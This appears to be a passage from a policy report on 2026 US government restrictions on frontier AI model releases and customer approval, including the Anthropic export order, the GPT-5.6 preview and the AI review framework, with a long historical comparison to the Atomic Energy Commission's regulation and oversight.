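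The case would have been hard to win on the facts. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual process for asking a court to set aside a federal agency's unreasonable decision, so a judge would probably not have weighed whether the jailbreak was serious enough. Legion could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond the statute, but courts set a high bar for such claims. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected FedEx's argument that Commerce had overstepped the same act by holding the company liable for forbidden parcels it carried unknowingly. Legion's best argument was the legal one that answering a prompt does not release a model.

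No judge ruled on the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had told Bloomberg why it sued: "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company?" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

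Kessler gave much the same answer at the July hearing, when Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next company join a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The president had set up the scheme ten days before the order. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

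## White House approval of customers for GPT-5.6 and later models

The voluntary scheme that Bera asked Kessler about began with an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which invited AI companies to let the government examine their strongest models before anyone else outside the companies used them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that by the end of the month officials were also approving customers for the company's new model, GPT-5.6, one at a time.

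### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that David Sacks and other technology figures had called Trump. The order he eventually signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instructs federal agencies but only asks companies to cooperate.

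It applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies by their cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The tests are classified, and officials share results with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered but not where the threshold lies.

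The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design a framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model it is building counts as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those partners.

Press reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. In the text, the period starts earlier, so the government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public.

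The stated purpose of the clause on selecting partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The clause contains no criteria for choosing between applicants and no procedure for those who are rejected. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Including community banks was sensible because they had no direct access to Claude Mythos in the spring.

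The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court. But it does not change the powers that agencies hold under other laws, including the export law that Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that action a "stark contradiction" of the order. The action contradicted the order's spirit, but the text only stops officials from using the order itself as a basis for licensing.

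OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, to run the evaluations. He said the benchmarking plan could cause confusion about how closely the NSA would scrutinise models (SiliconANGLE 2026, citing his interview with Politico).

### Thirteen days of limited access

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Altman told his staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. He wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, The Information).

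Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had objected in April to new users for Mythos, but that model was already in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. The order gave Lutnick's department only a consulting role in the framework, but his call carried more weight than that because he had just shut down Anthropic's models.

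OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to roughly 20 customers and named none of them, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used milder language than Altman's memo. It described the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is much less than needing the government's approval. In an account that falls between the two, the WIRED report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* says OpenAI sent officials a list and got feedback, but could not say how officials approved a customer.

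In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, found bugs and building blocks for exploits in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but it did not assemble a working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below the Critical level. The company said it was releasing the model in phases partly because no benchmark captures every way people might use a model. Altman posted that the limited release was "bad news", and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one.

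CAISI carried out the tests, much as Lehane had wanted, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (Axios, *Scoop* (2026)), and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026)). Without a list of the changes, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer, and competitors cannot learn from OpenAI's case what officials would want changed in their own models.

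A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the denial is hard to believe as an account of the previous two weeks, because OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders.

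The denial also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. If a hospital asks why it can't have the model, the White House can say that companies decide, and OpenAI can say that the government wanted a short list. Bovens's "problem of many hands" usually arises inside one organisation, but here it involved two, and each could truthfully point to the other's part in the decision.

### How a request can bind a company

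A company will treat a request as an order if it expects refusal to bring something worse. OpenAI had just seen its competitor Anthropic lose two models in one evening because of a letter that gave no details of the danger. The Decoder relays a report that Anthropic had worked with officials to look for flaws in Fable 5 before its release, and that they raised no objection when it announced its plans. If that is true, talking to the government offered little protection. A careful company would want explicit approval from every agency that could later object, which is roughly what Lutnick told Altman to get.

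The preview delayed OpenAI's launch by 13 days, while the order against Anthropic lasted 18. Counting only days lost, OpenAI should have refused unless it thought the chance of a similar order was above about 70% (13 divided by 18). But refusal was riskier than this calculation suggests, because on 26 June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return, and pulling a product that customers already depend on does more damage than launching it late. Both companies were also exploring public share sales, and investors dislike products that can be withdrawn suddenly.

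Fear of an order was probably only one of OpenAI's motives for limiting the launch. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI may also have valued the testing, or the political cover if something went wrong later. The request could still have put pressure on the company, and Altman's "bad news" suggests that he didn't see the limited launch as his own choice.

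The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. Fortune (2026) reports that Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised the June order, also saw an informal licensing regime. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) notes that the administration's decisions determine how the technology develops around the world, even though they are not regulation like the EU's AI Act.

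White House approval affects OpenAI as a licensing requirement would, but the procedure lacks the safeguards that licensing normally has. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, described what was missing as "No law. No process. No oversight." An agency that licenses pharmacies, by contrast, has to tell applicants what to prove, and a pharmacist it refuses can appeal.

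### Why a request is hard to challenge in court

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited particular legal provisions, so Legion LegalTech could sue and argue that he had exceeded them. The request to OpenAI would be much harder to challenge. American courts generally review an agency's decision only once it is final and has legal consequences, and the government would argue that OpenAI was free to refuse. The 2 June order can't support a claim either, because it creates no enforceable rights. OpenAI knows best what officials said, but it must bring its next model to the same people. An excluded customer has more reason to sue but much less evidence of what officials said.

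The constitutional route is more promising. Under the First Amendment, the government may not pressure a private company into restricting speech that the government could not restrict directly. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor withdrew the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor's compliance had not been truly voluntary.

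The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped serving gun groups. The justices unanimously held that such conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise views they dislike and try to persuade others, but they may not threaten to use their regulatory power to suppress those views.

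Parts of the GPT-5.6 episode look very similar. A regulator with the power to hurt a company asked it to stop dealing with third parties, and it complied. The comparison is weaker because both of those cases were about speech. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* explains that courts have treated code as speech only in narrow circumstances, where its expressive value outweighs its function. An official who delays a model because it can break into computers is not obviously suppressing an opinion. The argument would be much stronger if officials had approved a conservative think tank and turned away a liberal one.

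A plaintiff must also show that the pressure caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against social media users who blamed federal officials when platforms removed their posts, largely because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such material. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. Altman's post would help an excluded customer, because he wrote that the company had planned something else. But the customer would have had to file and win within 13 days, before the public release made the case pointless.

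### Testing a model and choosing its customers

Altman accepted government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", but he objected to the government picking his customers. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how the companies had been picked. These objections would still allow a strict review, in which a government could examine GPT-5.6 for a month, demand better safeguards and then leave the sales to OpenAI.

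The best argument for letting officials see the customer list is that they know about threats that companies don't. The NSA might know that foreign spies have broken into the network of an applicant that looks respectable on paper. OpenAI's checks of identity and business records would be unlikely to reveal this, and the NSA could not publish it without alerting the spies. Officials might also know that criminals are preparing to attack water companies, which would be a reason to move those companies up the list.

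This argument justifies a warning about a particular applicant, or even a veto, but not official approval of every customer or secrecy about the general criteria. Axios' source gave a different reason in June, which was about the model itself. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards. If the safeguards were too weak, limiting access to a short list of customers would give OpenAI time to fix them, but it wouldn't matter much whether OpenAI or the White House drew up the list.

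Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the rules on which customers get access first. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that AI companies might "game" the benchmarks to escape regulation, and a company can't easily train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But a hospital couldn't game a published rule that gives hospitals access before advertising agencies. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios he wanted clear regulation because it is hard to build "when there's a moving target".

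The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, such as a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while making the Democrats wait. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it concedes that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too. It argues that the public could not find out about such favouritism because neither the criteria nor the partners are public. The think tank would let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

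### The clearinghouse and the unpublished framework

The June order also required the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws, coordinates checks of them, reduces duplicate scanning and decides which repairs are most urgent. This was a useful job for a government to take on, because Glasswing had overwhelmed volunteer maintainers with reports.

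The launch announcement does not mention choosing who may use a model, but CNBC reported on 17 July that officials were now making that choice for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that the White House called participation "voluntary". Quartz (2026) summarized the same report as saying that Gold Eagle would become a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models.

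If so, the administration had gone beyond its own order, which covers partners in a separate section and describes their selection as a collaboration. There is a practical case for combining the two jobs, since the people who know which flaws are most urgent also know who needs to fix them. But the order had announced only a clearinghouse to sort bug reports, and the final say over access would make it a much more powerful body.

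Officials finished the review framework at the start of August and went through it with companies at the White House on August 4. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

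The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies without an invitation did not know what it contained, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmarks but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Small developers could not prepare for a review whose thresholds only their larger competitors had seen.

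Companies continued to submit models to the government. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through the voluntary review before releasing it in September, and Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick, who had warned him off in June, interviewed him at a G20 meeting that week. In its October rules, Anthropic at least told applicants that officials take part in some of its reviews.

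On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could be valuable if it published its findings, but these commitments concern how a company runs itself, and a refused customer would not learn the reason for the refusal from them.

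On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). If Clayton's job includes choosing customers, Congress will have one official to question about it. In June, Congress would have had to start with two White House offices and the Commerce Department, and the White House would have referred it to OpenAI.

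## How the Atomic Energy Commission was set up, overseen and broken up

The US Army ran the country's atomic programme at the end of the Second World War. For peacetime, Congress chose a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and wrote its powers and its overseers into a statute. Unlike the officials who restricted AI models in 2026, the AEC had a law designed for its job from the start, yet it still abused its powers more than once. Its history is therefore a good test of how much a statute can do.

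### Why Congress rejected military control

The War Department drafted the first bill in 1945. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the draft would have created a commission of five civilians and four military members and punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill because they feared that officers would keep basic physics secret and treat atomic energy purely as a weapon. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a rival bill for civilian control. President Truman backed it and signed the final version on 1 August 1946.

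The scientists got their civilian commission, but with harsher secrecy rules than the ones they had opposed. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a person who disclosed atomic secrets intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

The president nominated the AEC's five commissioners, and the Senate confirmed them. They served staggered five-year terms and could not hold any other job. The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. It also decided which researchers, doctors and companies could use the material. If it took someone's material and offered too little money, the owner could accept half the offer and sue for the rest.

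The law also created a new category of information, "Restricted Data", that was secret from the moment it existed, whereas a document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. Read literally, the law made a new bomb design secret even if a physicist had worked it out at home and no official knew of it. Employees of AEC contractors could see Restricted Data only after the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had cleared them.

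Congress kept some control over new industrial uses of atomic energy. Before the AEC could license one, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days in session to forbid the use.

### What each overseer could compel

| Overseer | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| President | Nominate commissioners, remove them for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and set the yearly output of fissionable material | Rely on any stated power to remove a commissioner over policy |
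| Senate | Reject a nominee | Remove a sitting commissioner without an impeachment |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Demand full information, summon witnesses and documents, and handle every bill on the subject | Cancel an AEC decision without a new law |
| Military Liaison Committee | Demand information on military matters and appeal to the president through the War or Navy secretary | Veto a decision itself |
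| General Advisory Committee | Give scientific advice at least four times a year | Compel anything |
| Courts | Set aside unlawful decisions | Act unless somebody sued |

The Joint Committee had nine members from each house of Congress, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with power over legislation. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a much greater duty than Lutnick had when four members of Congress sent him questions about Fable 5.

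But the committee's power was also a weakness of the system. It held its most important discussions in secret, so the rest of Congress rarely had enough information to disagree with it. It also wanted atomic energy to expand quickly. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot power plants. The bill narrowly failed. The committee was a real forum in Bovens's sense, but it most often asked the AEC why it was not building faster.

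The armed forces gradually regained some of the control they had lost in 1946. From the Eisenhower administration onward, they held nearly all the country's nuclear weapons (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*), but they needed the president's authority to use them.

The General Advisory Committee had nine civilian members, and its influence depended entirely on its reputation. Its first chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead. Five years later, the AEC used that advice against Oppenheimer.

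### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Oppenheimer, by then only a consultant to the AEC, asked for a hearing, which took place in April and May 1954.

The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, disliked Oppenheimer and helped choose the three-member board that heard the case and the lawyer who argued against him. The board read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day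 before the clearance was due to expire.

Oppenheimer received the FBI investigation and the AEC decision that the 1946 Act required, but the Act did not require the AEC to show an accused consultant the evidence. The AEC had its own written hearing rules, but nobody outside the agency made it follow them in time to help him.

The Senate imposed the first serious consequence in 1959, when it refused by 49 votes to 46 to confirm Strauss as Secretary of Commerce, partly because of the hearing and partly because of his long feud with Senator Clinton Anderson of the Joint Committee. In December 2022, after years of pressure from historians and senators, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the AEC's decision because the agency had broken its own rules. The annulment came 68 years after the decision and 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

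The AEC made the correction easier by publishing the hearing transcript in June 1954, though it had promised witnesses confidentiality. Strauss expected the transcript to justify the outcome, but his critics found their best evidence in it.

### The 1954 Act and the AEC's two duties

In August 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a law that let private companies build and run reactors. The country had no urgent need for the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials feared losing prestige and allies if Britain or the Soviet Union developed civilian nuclear power first.

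A company now needed two approvals from the AEC, a construction permit and later an operating licence. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, both reviewed each application, and the commissioners made the final decision. The 1954 Act, *Public Law 703*, has a section on hearings and judicial review, which opponents of a reactor could use to make the AEC hear them and then to challenge its decision in court. The organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI turned away have no such right.

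The law also required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from its hazards, while the agency kept its older job of making weapons. These duties conflicted whenever a safety question threatened to delay a reactor. Officials would see a delay at once, but an accident was only a possibility. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that the reactors would be built.

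### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a design that produces more fuel than it uses. Engineers understood fast breeders much less well than ordinary reactors. The outside safety experts told the AEC they did not have enough information to be sure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

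The AEC did not release this report, and its conclusions came out by accident. At a budget hearing in June, Strauss mentioned that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray revealed the experts' conclusions while arguing for research money. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for the report but did not receive it. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to grant a conditional permit that required the companies to settle the safety questions before running the reactor.

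Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, responded by proposing to make the safety experts a statutory body, require the AEC to publish their reports, and require it to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three reforms, but it badly wanted a separate bill that offered reactor owners $500 million of government insurance on top of the $60 million they could buy privately. Anderson attached his reforms to that bill, and Congress passed the package in August 1957, a year after the permit. The committee succeeded because it controlled something the agency wanted. The House committee that questioned Kessler in July 2026 had similar leverage over his enforcement budget.

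The reforms did not change the Fermi permit. Three labour unions challenged it on behalf of members who lived or worked near the site, and the AEC held long hearings before confirming it in 1959. The unions then went to court. Both sides agreed that the AEC had to find the reactor safe before letting it run, but they disagreed about whether it had to be just as certain before letting anyone build it. The appeals court ruled that it did and set the permit aside in 1960.

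The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians*. It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process, in which the AEC could issue a construction permit on "reasonable assurance" and leave the definite finding until later. The Court would not assume that the AEC would abuse the second step. Justice Douglas, dissenting, called this a "light-hearted approach" to a very dangerous process. He argued that once a company has spent millions on a reactor, there is pressure to let it run.

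Douglas better understood how agencies behave, although the majority's reading of the statute was reasonable. A first-of-its-kind reactor is hard to assess on paper, so requiring full proof of safety before construction might have meant never building one. The reactor partly melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the experts' caution was sensible, but not that the site was too dangerous, since the radiation stayed inside the plant.

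### Fallout and experiments on people

The AEC also tested nuclear weapons, and it controlled most of the information about the dangers of its tests. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to heavy fallout. The AEC waited until February 1955 to publish an account of how far such fallout could spread.

After that, independent scientists and the press forced a public argument. The Joint Committee held open hearings on fallout in 1957. Expert bodies lowered their recommended radiation limits, and the AEC adopted the new limits as binding rules from January 1961, about six years after its 1955 account. The correction worked because other countries were also measuring fallout, and the AEC could not classify their measurements.

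Experiments on people were much easier to hide. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the wartime bomb project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it. In April 1947 an AEC official wrote that the agency should not release documents about human experiments if doing so might turn public opinion against it or lead to lawsuits. The AEC's general manager set out requirements for patients' consent that year, but the agency did little to tell researchers about them.

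The public did not learn the full story for nearly 50 years. A House subcommittee published a staff report on the experiments in 1986, but few people noticed it. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the plutonium patients by name. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then began opening the files, and President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. In October 1995 the committee reported that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, many of them harmless tracer studies. It also found that the AEC had kept some information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits rather than to protect national security.

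The Joint Committee could have demanded all of these records, but that power is of little use to a body that doesn't know what to ask for or doesn't want to know what the records contain. For most of this period, no outsider had the legal means to demand them.

### Calvert Cliffs and the emergency cooling hearings

By the late 1960s electricity companies were ordering reactors faster than the AEC could review them. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. Congress then added to the work with the National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, which required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions.

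The AEC feared more delays and wrote rules that asked as little of itself as possible. Local environmental groups challenged them in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. They objected to four parts of the rules:

- The boards that held licensing hearings would ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them.
- Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation in hearings that the AEC had announced before 4 March 1971.
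- If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for example on water pollution, the AEC would not look further.
- For plants that already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changes until the owner applied for an operating licence.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC on 23 July 1971. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's reading of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act" (reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks*, 1971). He explained that a certificate of compliance with pollution limits doesn't settle whether a plant's benefits justify the pollution that remains. The court required the AEC to weigh benefits against pollution properly, but left it to the agency to decide whether any plant should get a licence. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental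 Policy Act* (1971) read the judgment as a warning to all other federal agencies.

This was the fastest of the four corrections, coming less than eight months after the AEC issued the rules. The challengers had a published rule to contest, a statute to measure it against and a right to sue. But Wright thought it unrealistic to expect that an outsider with enough information, energy and money would always come forward, so the AEC could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for complaints.

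The new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. In October 1971 he told a meeting of industrial groups that they should no longer expect the agency to fight their political battles.

He also inherited a dispute about what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In earlier, smaller reactors, engineers expected the concrete and steel containment building to hold even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that containment might fail in the new large reactors, which made emergency cooling the public's main protection.

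In late 1970 and early 1971 the AEC tested the idea on a simulated core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out, and about 90% of it escaped through the break that had caused the problem. A real core is 144 inches long and differs in other ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep it quiet and withheld information about the tests even from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to inform. It issued interim safety rules in June 1971, before its own study was complete.

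News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the interim rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC agreed to a public hearing, hoping to settle the matter for all reactors at once. The hearing began in early 1972 and lasted 135 days, producing over 22,000 pages of testimony in which AEC experts disagreed with one another. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. The hearing worked as a check on the AEC about a year after the tests, because outside critics had learned of results that the AEC had kept from its official overseer.

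### Captured, or correctable

Critics said that letting the AEC regulate nuclear power was like letting "the fox guard the henhouse". The cooling dispute is their best evidence. While its safety staff complained, the AEC moved money from research on the reactors that companies were building to its favourite project, the fast breeder. This and the Fermi permit suggest that the AEC set its priorities before anyone examined the risks.

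The companies did not feel that they controlled the AEC, though. One utility executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition, and the staff imposed requirements that the industry fought. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity that the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases. When two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory claimed that the AEC's radiation limits could cause thousands of cancers a year, most specialists thought they were exaggerating, but the AEC still proposed to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Most of this evidence comes from Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the AEC's successor and had some reason to be kind to the AEC. But they also say that the AEC's haste over the cooling problem supported its critics' charges.

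Both descriptions fit because they answer different questions. The AEC had a promoter's priorities, and its overseers in Congress mostly shared them. The law still let other people correct it, but how long that took depended heavily on secrecy. Environmental groups overturned a published rule within months, while the plutonium patients' families waited decades for the files. Civilian control, Senate confirmation and oversight by a powerful committee did not prevent either abuse of secrecy. Mistakes in an unpublished framework for reviewing AI models would probably also stay hidden for a long time, even if the officials who run it are competent.

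### The break-up of 1974

In the 1950s, after the Fermi dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered separating promotion from regulation but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have had trouble recruiting qualified people. By 1974 that argument was weak, and separation had gained supporters with opposite aims. Critics wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo and an energy crisis, wanted an agency that would license plants faster.

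The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and split its work between two new agencies. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The NRC opened in January 1975 with five commissioners, the final say on safety, and no duty to promote nuclear power. Its regulators had previously made recommendations to the AEC, which also promoted nuclear power.

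It is hard to establish whether the split made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a 1% longer review of a plant's operating licence was associated with about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events later, and concluded that the split achieved its purpose. The result held under many statistical controls, but it is direct evidence only about longer reviews, which an undivided AEC could also have carried out. The split did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when about half of a reactor core melted after equipment failures and operators' mistakes.

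Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, two years after the AEC ended, and divided its work among ordinary committees. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* still requires the NRC to keep those committees "fully and currently informed". Congress lost a group of specialists in atomic energy, but no single committee had exclusive control of the subject any longer.

The NRC's independence depends on presidents as well as on its statute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a complete revision of its regulations, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Chris Hanson. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the current reforms have made the agency more efficient, but they warn that careless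 changes could make it lose public confidence, as the AEC did.

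## How the Atomic Energy Commission chose who could use nuclear materials and information

In the first two years of the government's radioisotope programme, laboratories and hospitals sent in about 17 applications for radioactive material a week. Radioisotopes are unstable forms of ordinary elements that give off radiation. Doctors can trace a small dose of radioactive iodine through a patient's body, or use a larger dose to destroy diseased tissue. Before the war, physicists had made tiny amounts of radioisotopes in machines called cyclotrons. A reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, left over from the bomb project, could now make far more.

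This programme resembles choosing the users of an AI model more closely than reactor licensing does. The government controlled the main American supply of a new research tool that also had possible military uses, and officials had to choose among applicants who mostly had good reasons for wanting it.

### How an applicant got radioisotopes

The Army designed the programme before the AEC existed. *Information on Policy and Operations*, an index of the relevant Army documents, records that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, asked the National Academy of Sciences in February 1946 to nominate outside scientists to advise on distribution. The first shipment left the reactor on 2 August, the day after President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act.

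The Atomic Energy Commission's *Fourth Semiannual Report* (1948) explains how researchers applied for isotopes. A new applicant described the proposed research, its equipment for measuring radiation and its safety arrangements, and agreed to publish the results. Scientists in the AEC's Isotopes Division reviewed the application and passed it to outside advisers if necessary. The AEC supplied individuals only through institutions with suitable staff and equipment, and nobody could pass the material on without specific permission.

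While supplies were short, the AEC ranked requests in this order:

1. publishable research in the fundamental sciences that needed only small samples, including tracer studies on people;
2. medical treatment and diagnosis, and fundamental research that needed larger samples;
3. training at accredited institutions;
4. publishable applied research, including industrial research.

The AEC put small research projects ahead of treatment, probably because small samples let it serve many laboratories from a limited supply.

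The 1946 Act barred the AEC from supplying material to anyone not equipped to meet its safety standards. It also required the AEC to recall material from users who broke those standards or used it in ways their application had not described. Applicants could prepare to meet these requirements because the requirements concerned equipment and conduct rather than general merit.

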